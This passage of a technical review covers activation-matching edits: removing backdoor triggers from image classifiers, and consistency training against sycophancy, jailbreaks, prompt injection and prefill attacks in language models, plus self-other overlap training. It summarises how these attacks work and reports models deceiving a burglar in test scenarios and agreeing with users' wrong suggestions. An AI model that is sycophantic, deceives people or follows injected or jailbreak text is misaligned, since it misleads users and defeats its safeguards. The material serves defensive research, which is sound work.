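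Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, applied rank-one edits to classifiers they had trained on data in which some pictures carried a small pattern and a false label. The pattern later acted as a trigger for the wrong class. The edit maps the key from a picture with the trigger to the value from a clean copy, which makes it a fixed-target collision edit. The attack success rate is the share of pictures with the trigger that the network assigns to the attacker's class.

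| Method | Clean samples used | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | 93.67% | 99.94% | 69.05% | 87.24% |
| Fine-tuning | 20 | 91.58% | 13.22% | 68.42% | 21.86% |
| Edit to the last layer | 1 | 92.93% | 2.57% | 67.87% | 3.01% |
| Edit with automatic choice of layer | 1 | 93.65% | 1.34% | 66.77% | 1.61% |
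| Edit with automatic choice of layer | 20 | 93.61% | 0.26% | 68.84% | 0.12% |

One clean sample was enough to disable the trigger almost completely, but the best single-sample edit lowered ImageNet accuracy by 2.28 percentage points, about nine times the loss that Santurkar and colleagues allowed. With 20 samples, the loss fell to 0.21 points.

In another test, the researchers made the edit using a trigger in the bottom-right corner, then moved the trigger elsewhere. Attack success was 6.4% in the original corner and about 9% in three other places, compared with more than 99% in all four before the edit. The training data had included the trigger in all four places, so this was an easier test than the one with unfamiliar snow.

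The same paper includes a case where a successful edit lowers accuracy. In a collection of skin photographs, coloured patches appeared only beside benign lesions, and a classifier learned to use them. It scored 87.5% on pictures with patches and 61.5% on pictures without. After an edit with ten clean samples, the scores were 62.5% and 61.0%. The gap between the two scores, which shrank from 26 points to 1.5, is a better measure of this edit than the number of errors it corrected.

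Yang, Akhtar and colleagues argue that adapting a network to an unfamiliar setting is harder than this kind of repair, for two reasons. The first is that C may not cover the new keys, so the update can disturb existing associations. This is hard to reconcile with AlphaEdit, which is designed to make changes along directions that ordinary keys don't use. The second, more convincing reason is that when inputs vary a lot, one example is a poor guide to the rest, as a single snow texture is to slush, ice and fresh powder.

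### Robustness to blur, noise and other shifts

Brown and colleagues tested whether edits still work when conditions change. Their main test used the 136 datasets they made from 17 concepts and 8 styles. They applied 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five levels of severity, which gave 95 corrupted versions of each validation set. They report results for VGG16 and a Vision Transformer.

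The experiments compared several ways of changing the weights. Some minimised a collision loss by changing one whole layer, all layers up to that one, or one layer through a low-rank update. Others fine-tuned one or more layers on labels.

Two robustness penalties, both based on accuracy under a shift, summarise the results. A negative value means the edited network is less robust.

- The original-task penalty concerns corrupted versions of ordinary pictures. After a snow edit, these might be blurred pictures from all 1,000 ImageNet classes.
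- The editing-task penalty concerns corrupted pictures of the edited concept, such as blurred photographs of vehicles on snow.

Ordinary pictures and pictures of the edited concept need different baselines. For ordinary pictures, the natural baseline is the unedited network's accuracy on the same corrupted pictures. If accuracy on blurred pictures was 40% before the edit and 38% after it, the edit lowered accuracy by two percentage points. The unedited network was already failing on the edited concept, so for those pictures it makes more sense to compare the edited network's accuracy on corrupted and uncorrupted versions.

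Every method had negative penalties, but the methods' ranking depended on which penalty was used. On ordinary pictures, methods that changed less of the network generally kept more robustness, and Bau and colleagues' rewriting method lost less than fine-tuning the full network. On the edited concept, direct low-rank editing did poorly for both networks. An engineer who tested the methods only on corrupted ordinary pictures could therefore choose one whose correction fails in fog.

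Changing fewer weights does not guarantee robustness. In separate tests on CLIP with labelled data, Brown and colleagues measured accuracy on corrupted images and on paintings and drawings of ImageNet classes. Fine-tuning one layer often preserved more accuracy than fine-tuning the whole model, but for some layers it preserved less.

### How much does low rank explain?

Brown and colleagues conclude that much of rewriting's effectiveness comes from its low rank. Their evidence is that direct low-rank editing was competitive with rewriting, even though it doesn't use key statistics to choose a direction. This shows that an edit can correct new pictures without the statistics, but showing that low rank is the reason requires a separate comparison of low-rank and full-rank edits.

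In the ablation by Santurkar and colleagues, removing the rank-one constraint made their edits worse. But this removed both the chosen direction and the limit on rank, so the ablation alone can't show which mattered. Together, the two studies make a reasonable case that the limit on rank matters more, because edits got only slightly worse when the direction was dropped and the rank kept low, but much worse when both were dropped. The case is not conclusive because the studies used different training sets and different code.

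It also applies only to accuracy on uncorrupted pictures. Direct low-rank editing does poorly on corrupted pictures of the edited concept, which suggests that the key statistics contribute something that low rank alone does not.

### Weaknesses of the robustness study

The training pairs covered every label in the validation sets. Brown and colleagues took ten pictures from each ImageNet class that had at least 20 suitable ones, and they acknowledge that this makes their task easier than one with pairs from a single class. Covering every label also hides damage to classes missing from the training data, the main fault that the 2021 study found in fine-tuning. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of how the methods compare when an engineer has pictures from only one class.

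The training and test pictures also overlapped, because the editing pairs came from ImageNet's validation set and the test for ordinary inputs used corrupted copies of that set. On average, an edit used the uncorrupted versions of 0.215% of the test pictures for training. The highest share was 1.04%, for the concept "person". This overlap is unlikely to have changed the main finding. Training on those pictures would tend to make the edited networks look more robust, but they were still less robust.

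The effect of the mean-centring error in the rewriting code is harder to assess. If the error weakened rewriting, the comparison favoured direct low-rank editing more than it should have.

Another problem is that they selected and scored edits on the same pictures. They saved the weights with the best validation accuracy and compared methods using the best layer for each edit. Rewriting and direct low-rank editing also had about ten random starts each. If results are normally distributed, the best of ten runs averages about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. This favours both methods over those that ran once, but doesn't bias the comparison between the two. Scoring edits on a separate test set, as Santurkar and colleagues did for their repainted pictures, would remove the bias.

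### Diagnosing a failed edit

The table lists failures from these studies and failures that follow from the mathematics of the edit. It gives the causes to investigate first, though a symptom can have other causes.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The loss stays high | The learning rate is too low, or similar keys need very different values | Search learning rates over several orders of magnitude, then try another layer |
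| The loss is zero, but most pictures get the same class | The layer has collapsed and its output no longer depends on the picture | Take smaller steps or use the fixed-target form |
| The network's response to the reference input changes | The two keys are similar, so the update moves both values | Weight the update by C, or add the reference input's value as a constraint |
| The trained pair collides, but new pictures of the same concept don't improve | The edit has overfitted one picture or texture | Add pairs with other textures, lower the rank or stop earlier |
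| The class in the pairs improves and other classes get worse | The edit has learned the class as well as the concept | Replace labels with a collision loss, and take pairs from several classes |
| Overall accuracy holds, but a few classes fail | Those classes depend on the concept, as "ski" depends on snow | Test them separately, and narrow or abandon the edit if they matter |
| Overall accuracy falls | The update acts along directions that ordinary keys use | Weight the update by C, use more pairs or interpolate towards the original weights |
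| The correction works on clear pictures and fails on blurred ones | Blur changes the keys, so the update no longer fits them | Compare layers and methods on corrupted pictures of the concept |
| Accuracy on changed inputs exceeds accuracy on reference inputs | Training has taught the network the test classes | Test on classes that don't appear in the pairs |
| Results vary widely between runs | A low-rank edit depends on its random start | Run several starts, choose on one set of pictures and report on another |

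## Matching activations in language models

Besides correcting image classifiers' mistakes, researchers use this kind of loss to change how a language model behaves towards its users. One target is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user's stated opinion. A model may answer a multiple-choice question correctly when given the question alone, but switch to answer A when the user adds "I like answer A". The question alone is the reference input, x, and the question with the opinion is the changed input, x'.

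Another kind of pair uses a plain harmful request as the reference input and a jailbreak version of it as the changed input. A jailbreak rewords the request or surrounds it with other text so that a model complies when it would normally refuse.

In the snow edit, the loss compared activations at the same layer whose weights changed, and every earlier layer stayed frozen. For language models, researchers usually compare activations in one set of places and train weights in another, often throughout the network. The keys then change during training, so the closed-form solutions no longer apply. One reason to train so widely is that the misleading text is at different token positions from the start of the answer. Attention carries information between positions, so it is a natural part of the network to train.

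The two inputs also differ in length. Two versions of a photograph have the same pixel grid, but adding a sentence to a text shifts every token after it, so the engineer has to decide which tokens correspond.

### Activation Consistency Training

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, introduced Activation Consistency Training (ACT). It compares vectors in the residual stream, the running total that each token position carries through a transformer and to which every layer adds its output. The loss for one pair is the average, over layers l and matching token positions t, of

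‖ h(x'; θ, t, l) − sg[ h(x; θ₀, t, l) ] ‖².

Here h is the residual-stream vector, θ the current weights and θ₀ the weights before training. The stop-gradient operator, sg, treats the expression inside it as a constant when gradients are computed, so ACT has a fixed target.

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) computes the target activations once and stores them, so each training step runs only the changed prompt. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) runs the reference prompt again at every step and blocks gradients through the result. If that run uses the current weights, the targets can drift during training, even though no gradient pushes them towards the changed prompt's activations. The paper's main finding is that consistency training can strengthen bad behaviour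 a model already has.

Irpan and colleagues computed the loss at every layer but trained only the attention weights, to save memory. They multiplied the loss by 10⁻⁴, because even small gradients from activations can change a model's behaviour a lot.

### What a perfect match would achieve

Before training, Irpan and colleagues tested whether equal activations would reduce sycophancy. They recorded the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, on the reference prompt. They then ran the changed prompt and overwrote its activations with the recorded ones, a technique called activation patching. They padded on the left to make the two prompts the same length. They patched only the prompt's activations, and the model then wrote its answer normally.

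The test questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many academic subjects, and the user always suggested a wrong answer. Without patching, the model avoided the suggested answer 49% of the time. Patching only layer 20 raised this to 65%, and patching every layer raised it to 86%.

The last figure is close to the best that matching could achieve. Gemma 2 2B answers 61% of the unmodified questions correctly. If its errors are spread evenly over the three wrong options, it would choose any particular wrong option 13% of the time without a user suggesting it, and so avoid that option 87% of the time. Irpan and colleagues attribute the remaining 14% of cases partly to such errors and partly to the model attending to the user's opinion while it writes.

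The earlier argument that a match at one layer is enough holds only for the first token of the answer, so the result for layer 20 doesn't contradict it. If every prompt position matches after layer 20, the later layers must make the same prediction for that token. But the model processes each new token from the first layer, and in the first 20 layers the new token attends to unmatched prompt activations, so the user's opinion can still influence the rest of the answer. A full collision therefore has to cover all the layers when the model writes more than one token.

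Training improved the score much less than patching did. ACT raised the small model's score from 48.9% to 64.0%, about the same as the one-layer patch. Training only the second half of the layers gave 60.0%, with slightly better accuracy on unmodified questions (60.0% compared with 58.6%). Irpan and colleagues conclude that sycophancy does not arise only in the later layers, but their evidence is a small difference in one small model.

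### Which tokens to match

At first, Irpan and colleagues matched activations at all token positions, but this led to what they call "divergent behavior". They then restricted the loss to the longest sequence of tokens that both prompts end with.

Suppose the changed prompt is "I like answer A, but what do you think?" followed by a question. The shared ending is the whole question, and the loss compares each of its words with the same word in the other prompt. The words of the opinion have no counterpart there. Matching every position would train the model to give "like" the activations of padding or an unrelated word, which could affect other prompts because the same weights process "like" in them too. This is probably why the first attempt failed, although Irpan and colleagues don't test the explanation. Matching the whole image worked for VGG16 because every position on the grid had a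 true counterpart.

The position of the misleading text also matters. In these models, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so tokens before the added text have identical activations in both prompts. If the opinion comes first, the shared ending contains everything in the question that the opinion could affect. If it comes last, the shared ending is only the few formatting tokens between the user's turn and the model's. Irpan and colleagues say that this makes ACT less effective against jailbreaks that add text at the end, though it still reduced them.

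Shah and colleagues trained on jailbreaks that reword the whole request, so the two prompts shared no user text, only an ending of about six tokens, but the resulting defence was still strong on most of their models. They found that it amounted to a nearly constant shift in the activations at the start of the model's turn. Adding this shift to the original model's activations made it refuse jailbreaks, and subtracting it from the trained model's activations made that model comply again. At low strengths, the shift had little effect on harmless prompts.

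They also protected ordinary prompts explicitly. For a harmless prompt q, they added the term

λ ‖ h(q; θ) − h(q; θ₀) ‖²,

summed over the same layers and kinds of position. It is zero before training and grows with any change in the model's response to q. MEMIT's penalty on disturbing ordinary keys does the same job for a single linear layer.

### Activations or output tokens as the target

The main alternative is to match the model's words. In Bias-Augmented Consistency Training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024, the engineer saves the model's answer, y, to the reference prompt, then fine-tunes the model to give the same answer to the changed prompt, x', by minimising −log p(y | x'). As in ACT, nobody has to write a correct answer.

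Irpan and colleagues compared the two on five Google models. For jailbreaks, they trained only on pairs where the model refused the plain request and complied with the disguised one, so that the reference behaviour was refusal. The sycophancy columns below give the share of questions on which the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion. The jailbreak columns give the share of attacks that succeeded on one of their two test sets.

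| Model | Suggestion avoided, before | After ACT | After BCT | Jailbreak success, before | After ACT | After BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 64.0% | 61.7% | 54.4% | 16.9% | 2.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 82.4% | 80.0% | 71.3% | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% | 88.8% | 72.4% | 33.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 80.1% | 79.5% | 76.4% | 56.3% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% | 67.8% | 52.2% | 2.9% |

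The two methods performed about equally on sycophancy. BCT did much better on jailbreaks, but it also made models refuse more harmless requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash originally answered 98.1% of harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak, compared with 73.1% after BCT and 95.2% after ACT. Part of the gap between BCT and ACT reflects how Irpan and colleagues chose among training runs, since some BCT runs refused less often but were less safe. Training Gemini with both losses at once gave almost the same results as BCT alone, perhaps because ACT's small weight let the BCT gradient dominate.

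The two methods also change the model in different ways. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B with BCT, the model learned to treat the two prompts alike, but the distance between their activations rose. When they trained it with ACT, the BCT loss hardly fell.

Shah and colleagues found a different ranking in five models that write out their reasoning before answering. Besides jailbreaks, they tested prompt injection, in which a document or other data contains instructions that the model should not follow. They used static attacks, which follow fixed patterns, and adaptive attacks, each generated by a second model that they trained by trial and error to defeat one particular defended model.

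On GPT-OSS-20B, static injections from one benchmark succeeded 29.6% of the time against ACT and 4.4% against BCT. Adaptive injections succeeded less often against ACT (37.0%) than against BCT (57.4%). ACT did better than BCT against adaptive injections on every model except Phi-4-reasoning, though neither method protected Gemma 4 well. ACT also brought the success rate of adaptive jailbreaks close to zero on three of the five models. It reduced general accuracy slightly more than BCT did.

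One possible explanation is the length of the answers. For a reasoning model, BCT has to imitate hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning, while ACT still trains on about six positions. In one test, Shah and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with text from the undefended model that agreed to help. The ACT model could still refuse afterwards, whereas the BCT model complied in their published example. But the two studies used different models, attacks and amounts of data, so they don't establish that reasoning reverses the ranking. The later study used about 100 jailbreak pairs per model, compared with 830 to 1,330 in the earlier one.

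Both kinds of target constrain more than the behaviour an engineer wants to change. For example, a model's reasoning may openly mention that the user prefers answer A. Both losses discourage mentioning this, because neither the saved answer nor the reference activations come from a prompt containing that preference. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that, among the answers a cue still swayed, fewer mentioned the cue after BCT. They did not test ACT.

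Their alternative matches only how often a behaviour occurs with and without the cue. If a model picks the suggested answer in 40% of samples with the cue and 5% without it, reinforcement learning rewards samples that move the first rate towards the second, without constraining the wording. This reduced sycophancy on unfamiliar kinds of cue at least as much as BCT did, and models mostly still mentioned the cue. It needed only 64 questions, but 256 sampled answers for each.

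### Matching feed-forward activations or attention

A transformer offers other things to match besides the residual stream. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, tested two of them:

- MLP Consistency Training (MLPCT) matches the activations inside each feed-forward part, after its non-linearity and before its second matrix. The feed-forward weights stay frozen, so training has to change what attention delivers to them.
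- Attention Consistency Training (AttCT) matches attention weights, which are the shares of attention that a token gives to itself and to each earlier token. The aim is to stop a user's opinion from drawing attention away from the question.

MLPCT measures the angle between two vectors, with the loss 1 − cos(a, b), so it ignores their lengths. The vectors (1, 2) and (2, 4) count as a perfect match, although they are not a collision in the strict sense. AttCT compares two sets of shares, P and Q, through their average M = (P + Q)/2. Its loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

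½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. This loss is zero only when P and Q are equal, and it can never exceed ln 2. In trials with other losses for attention, some grew very large or unstable.

Two tokens with the same attention weights can still have different activations, because the tokens they attend to may have different contents.

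Gautam and colleagues trained five open models with each method. The sycophancy columns show how much of the cue's original influence remained, and the last column shows the success rate of harmful requests from the previous table's benchmark.

| Method | Influence left, unfamiliar cues | Influence left, MMLU | Successful harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 100% | 100% | 35% |
| BCT | 78% | 95% | 36% |
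| ACT | 4% | 3% | – |
| MLPCT | 19% | 10% | 37% |
| AttCT | 1.9% | 8.5% | 27% |

(The paper gives jailbreak figures for ACT in one place and says in another that it did not evaluate ACT on jailbreaks, so the table omits them.)

AttCT was best on unfamiliar cues and, on average, on jailbreaks, while ACT was best on MMLU. AttCT's effect on jailbreaks varied widely between models. It cut the success rate on Gemma 3 4B from 51% to 23% but raised it from 6% to 27% on Qwen3-4B, which had refused almost everything before training. None of the methods did well on a separate set of sycophancy questions, many about political and philosophical opinions. The untrained models agreed with the user 90% of the time on these questions, and the trained models 78% to 84%.

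BCT's poor result on sycophancy conflicts with the earlier study, where it matched ACT, even though both studies included Gemma 3 4B. In the new study, BCT barely changed the cue's influence on MMLU answers (0.520 before, 0.524 after), while ACT removed almost all of it. BCT may have had too little training to have an effect, so this comparison is weak evidence against output targets in general.

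Another of their comparisons shows how much the details of training matter. On Gemma 3 4B, MLPCT cut sycophancy by 87% with the angle-based loss, by 69% with the ordinary mean squared error, and by only 33% when they scaled both vectors to length one before taking the mean squared error. They suggest that the scaling discards useful information about magnitude. But for two vectors of length one with n entries, the mean squared error is exactly

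(2/n)(1 − cos(a, b)),

which is the angle-based loss times a constant. Both losses ignore length and have the same minimum. The difference must come from the optimisation, most likely from a loss thousands of times smaller.

They also varied which weights they trained and, separately, the layers where they computed the loss. Training all four attention matrices instead of two improved MLPCT's reduction from 87% to 93%. Computing its loss only in the last quarter of the layers lowered the reduction to 80%. For AttCT, using only the last quarter for the loss worked as well as using all the layers, or slightly better.

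The three internal methods shifted the activations in the middle of Gemma 3 4B in similar directions, with an average cosine of about 0.75 at the attention output. BCT's shift there was unrelated to theirs, with a cosine near zero. Gautam and colleagues then took questions that the original model got wrong and an internally trained model got right. Copying one residual-stream vector from the ACT model into the original at layer 26 corrected 78% of them. Unlike in the earlier patching test, they read the answer from the next token, so later tokens could not bring the cue back.

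### When the reference prompt has no matching tokens

Internal matching fails when the changed input has no proper counterpart. One example is a prefill attack, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, such as an agreement to help, and lets the model continue. Tokens attend only to earlier tokens, so every prompt token has the same activations with and without the attack. The ACT, MLPCT and AttCT losses over the shared prompt are therefore zero before training starts, and so are their gradients. The attack affects only the tokens of the answer, which the reference prompt doesn't have.

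BCT can train at those positions. For this attack, Gautam and colleagues took the model's original prediction for the first word of its answer and trained the model to make the same prediction after every word the attacker had written. This completely removed the attack's effect on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B, where the attack had raised compliance by 52 and 36 percentage points respectively. But they also trained on some written refusals, so consistency training may not account for the whole improvement.

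ACT left the attack about as strong on Llama (50 points) and made it much stronger on Gemma (80 points). A loss that stays at zero can't cause such a change, so some other part of the training must have moved the weights.

When a user rejects answer after answer in a long conversation, some Gemma models begin to write in language that resembles emotional distress. Gautam and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B everyday requests and maths puzzles, and responded to its answers with twenty neutral rejections in a row. The table shows how often another model rated its last reply as highly distressed.

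| Training | Everyday requests | Maths puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.4% | 89.3% |
| Ordinary instructions | 78.4% | 46.7% |
| BCT | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ACT | 89.6% | 86.7% |
| MLPCT | 88.8% | 94.7% |
| AttCT | 84.8% | 90.7% |

All three internal methods made results worse on everyday requests. On the puzzles, ACT's final distress score was slightly lower than the untrained model's, but its average over the whole conversation was higher (5.31 on a ten-point scale, compared with 4.50).

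Gautam and colleagues give two reasons. First, the reference prompt contained only the question, while the loss covered several hundred tokens, including the model's last answer and the user's rejection. Most of those tokens have no counterpart in the reference prompt, so many different activations satisfy the loss, and none of them corresponds specifically to staying calm. Second, the losses act on every part of the activation equally, although distress may depend on only a few directions.

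These reasons are a better explanation for why matching activations didn't help than for why it did harm. Training on ordinary instructions also increased distress on everyday requests, so some of the harm may come from fine-tuning of any kind. BCT had an easier task because its targets were calm answers to the original question, some of which another model had rewritten to fit the tone. An engineer who can write the desired reply has less need for a collision objective.

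The paper contradicts itself on whether the calmer model was also safer. Its main text reports that the success rate of harmful requests rose from 49% to 87% after this training. Its appendix gives the same two numbers as refusal rates, which would be an improvement.

### Matching "you" and "Bob"

Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, matched a model's activations on prompts about itself with its activations on prompts about somebody else. In sycophancy and jailbreak pairs, by contrast, the changed prompt contains something that the model should ignore. They took the idea of matching self and other from neuroscience, where studies have found that unusually altruistic people have more similar brain responses to their own distress and to other people's. They reasoned that a model should deceive others less if it processes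 advice to others as it processes advice to itself.

One training pair consists of these two openings:

- "You have the goal of stealing" an item, followed by a request to suggest one room to "yourself".
- "Bob has the goal of stealing" the same item, followed by a request to suggest one room to "Bob".

The loss is the mean squared error between the two prompts' activations at the output of one attention layer: layer 19 in Mistral 7B, layer 20 in Gemma 2 27B and layer 57 in CalmeRys 78B. The researchers trained low-rank adapters, which add small updates to the query and value matrices in attention. Adapters after the chosen layer can't affect the loss, so training in effect changes only the layers up to that point, as in Brown and colleagues' global version of the task.

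This is a moving-target objective because both prompts run through the model at every step. The loss would therefore fall just as far if the model came to treat itself as it had treated Bob.

In the main test, Carauleanu and colleagues told the model that it was in a house with a burglar called Bob. One room held a cheap object and another held an expensive one that both the model and Bob wanted to steal. Bob asked where the expensive object was, and the model's answer counted as deceptive if it pointed him to the cheap object's room. The extra scenarios, "Treasure Hunt" and "Escape Room", put the same choice in new settings. The figures are percentages of deceptive answers, averaged over five training runs for trained models.

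| Scenario | Mistral 7B, before | After | Gemma 2 27B, before | After | CalmeRys 78B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burglar | 73.6 | 17.3 | 100 | 9.4 | 100 | 2.7 |
| Treasure Hunt | 100 | 99.68 | 100 | 0 | 99.6 | 0 |
| Escape Room | 98.8 | 59.2 | 98.8 | 6.6 | 100 | 0.5 |

Asking the models to be honest had almost no effect on the burglar test. Mistral still deceived Bob 73.2% of the time, and the other two always did. Training worked well on the two larger models, including in the new settings. On Mistral, its effect depended heavily on the wording and was practically zero in the Treasure Hunt. The workshop version of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* reports that Mistral's deception rate fell from 95.2% to 15.9%, so the starting rate also seems to depend on the details of the test.

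General ability declined little. On MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, Mistral's score stayed at about 7.3, while Gemma's fell from 8.81 to 8.40 and CalmeRys's from 8.96 to 8.5.

### Did the overlap cause the honesty?

Carauleanu and colleagues also measured the distance between the two prompts' activations across the whole network. In the feed-forward layers, the mean squared distance fell from 0.107 to 0.078 in Mistral and from 0.593 to 0.315 in CalmeRys. In Gemma it was 0.527 both before and after training, even though deception had dropped by about 90 percentage points. They then looked at Gemma's attention layers, where the distance had fallen from 11 to 7.67.

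This is weaker support than it seems. The researchers turned to the attention layers only after the first measure showed no change, and the loss acts on an attention layer, so some decrease there was to be expected. Gemma's behaviour changed without any measurable increase in feed-forward overlap, so honest answers can't all depend on this overlap.

The burglar test also can't distinguish honesty from a simpler change, in which the model answers as though it were choosing a room for itself. Because Bob has the same goal as the model, this change also leads it to name the room with the expensive object, which counts as honest. In one published example, the trained Mistral model named the right room but added that the cheap object in the other room was a decoy to mislead others. A better test would give Bob a different goal, so that the honest and self-interested answers would be different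 rooms.

In one version of the most common objection to the method, a user asks an assistant for coffee. A helpful assistant should bring it to the user rather than get one for itself, but an assistant that really processed "you" and "the user" alike could not reliably do this.

Carauleanu and colleagues respond that they want to reduce only unnecessary differences. In the language models, they matched a single layer on a narrow set of prompts. In a separate experiment with simulated agents in a simple game, they added a second loss term that penalised changes to the agents' movements. They propose a similar term for language models, but did not use one.

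They also checked whether the models could still tell themselves from Bob. In a scenario called "Perspectives", the model finds an object in one room and Bob finds the same kind of object in another. The model must say where Bob thinks the object is. Mistral and Gemma answered correctly every time before and after training, while CalmeRys fell from 100% to 95.2%. The check rules out a complete merging of the two, but it is easy, because the prompt states which room Bob explored and that he mentioned the object there. The model also doesn't have to act on a difference between its own wishes and Bob's, as it does in the coffee example.

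Another objection is that a more capable model might keep accurate knowledge of the difference between itself and others in layers that the loss doesn't reach. Later training could also restore the distinction, because predicting other people's behavior often depends on it. Carauleanu and colleagues discuss two further risks. The model could deceive itself as well as others, though they expect false beliefs to hurt its performance, which would discourage this. It could also become incoherent on the training prompts alone and behave as before elsewhere, which they suggest countering by rephrasing and translating the pairs. They acknowledge that their scenarios are simple, and propose testing the method on models deliberately trained to hide their intentions.

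## What matched activations control and what they do not

Matching activations doesn't mathematically guarantee that a classifier will ignore snow or that a language model will become more honest, although researchers hope for these effects. The actual guarantee is much weaker, and most claims beyond it depend on conditions that the loss doesn't measure.

### Exact equality fixes all later computation

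If the later layers receive exactly the same activations for x and x', they return the same output. Brown and colleagues call this step trivial, and it is the only thing a collision guarantees. The guarantee also applies to anything an engineer later attaches after layer l, such as a second classifier, because it would receive the same vector for both inputs.

The match has to include everything that the later layers use. In a language model, matching only the last token is not enough, because later attention layers also read the other positions. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, a study of questions reworded without changing the task. Even if an experimenter gives the last token the activations it had in the original question, the rest of the reworded prompt can still influence the answer. The match therefore has to cover every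 position that later layers read, at a point after the skip path and the layer's output have been combined.

### Approximate equality does not

Training usually leaves a small gap between the two vectors. The loss measures the size of this gap, but the effect on the output also depends on its direction. Suppose layer l has two activations, a₁ and a₂, and the later layers compute the score 100a₁ + a₂:

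- The gap (0.1, 0) has a squared length of 0.01 and changes the score by 10.
- The gap (0, 0.1) has a squared length of 0.01 and changes the score by 0.1.

If the network outputs "police van" whenever the score is above zero, and the reference input scores 5, a gap of (−0.1, 0) changes the output, while a gap of (0, −0.1) barely changes the score.

Normalisation can enlarge a gap too. Layer normalisation rescales a vector so that its entries have a standard spread. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) bounds the gap after layer normalisation by ε/s, where ε is the gap's length beforehand and s is the smaller of the two vectors' standard deviations. The gap can grow tenfold if s is 0.1, and it shrinks at least tenfold if s is 10. A loss that is harmless at one layer can therefore be serious at another.

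Real networks also respond more strongly to errors in some directions than in others. *KLI-Quant* (Song, Dong and colleagues, 2026) divided the output space of layers in a video generator into 16 parts and added random errors of equal energy to each part in turn. Within a layer, errors in the most harmful part affected the final output up to 4.4 times as much as errors in the least harmful one. Each part contains many directions, so this method averages out the extremes. *Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) found that the effect of a disturbance in GPT-2 could vary by up to three orders of magnitude with its direction. That ratio depends heavily on the smallest effects measured, but the paper also found only a weak correlation between a disturbance's size and its effect.

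Language models often absorb small disturbances to their activations, so that later layers hardly change, which researchers call an activation plateau. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found that this tolerance depends on a disturbance's direction as well as its size, with sensitivity varying by a factor of up to about 70 across directions. The models were more sensitive along directions that represent a single concept than along mixtures of two such directions. They found the concept directions by averaging the activation differences between matched prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home".

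A collision pair produces the same kind of difference. In a linear layer, each step of gradient descent on one pair multiplies the remaining gap by a constant, so the gap shrinks but keeps its direction. If training stops early, the remaining gap is a weaker version of the snow signal, which later layers may be well suited to detect. Even if those layers tolerate random noise, that is poor evidence that they will ignore this signal.

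One remedy is to weight the loss by the effect on the output. Let e be the gap and J the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the change in each of the network's m final outputs per unit change in each activation. For small gaps, the mean squared change in the output is about

eᵀGe, with G = JᵀJ/m.

In the example with the score 100a₁ + a₂, this gives 100 for the first gap and 0.01 for the second, although the two gaps are equally long. Song and colleagues estimate an average G without labels by sending random vectors backwards through the unmodified network. They use it to compress networks, so their results don't show how well it would work for edits.

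The approximation can also fail. Hu, Wang and colleagues used a similar linear estimate halfway through Qwen3-32B to predict which rewordings would turn a right answer into a wrong one. It scored 0.683, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The right answer's lead over the closest alternative, measured before the rewording, was a better predictor, scoring 0.869. The same gap in activations is more likely to change the answer when the network was already nearly undecided.

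The final outputs are therefore worth comparing directly. An engineer can run x through the original network and x' through the edited one, then compare all the scores without needing labels.

### A close fit can still fail to work

*A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (Zhang and Xin, 2026) tested whether one language model could use another's activations if those activations closely matched its own. Zhang and Xin trained a linear map from the activations of Pythia-160M to those of the larger Pythia-410M. The mapped vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as the larger model's own activations, with an average cosine of 0.97. Zhang and Xin then inserted the mapped vectors at one layer of the larger model while it answered 396 multi-step reasoning questions.

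| Activations at the chosen layer | Responses containing the right answer |
|---|---|
| The model's own | 8.84% |
| The model's own, removed and reinserted | 8.84% |
| Mapped from the smaller model | 0.25% |
| Mapped and rescaled to the usual length | 0.76% |
| Mapped from a different question | 0.59% |
| Random, with the usual length | 0% |

The mapped vectors had an average length of 0.85 instead of about 69, but correcting their length recovered almost nothing. The error in direction was also larger than it appears from the cosine, because two vectors of length 69 with a cosine of 0.97 are about 17 apart, nearly a quarter of their length.

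This was a harder test than a collision edit, because the activations came from a different model. The larger model also got few questions right to begin with, and Zhang and Xin tried only one pair of models, one layer and one kind of map. Still, the result is a good reason not to report a high cosine or a low loss as evidence that an edit works. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for networks whose layers are all linear. How well one network's hidden activations predicted another's depended mainly on the type of solution the two networks had learned, and much less on whether they computed the same function.

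The obvious alternative to matching activations is to train on the output. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) joined the first part of one image classifier to the last part of another with a linear map. Accuracy collapsed at several layers when they fitted the map to activations by least squares. Training the map to reproduce the second network's outputs instead made the joined network nearly as accurate as the original on one architecture and avoided collapse on another.

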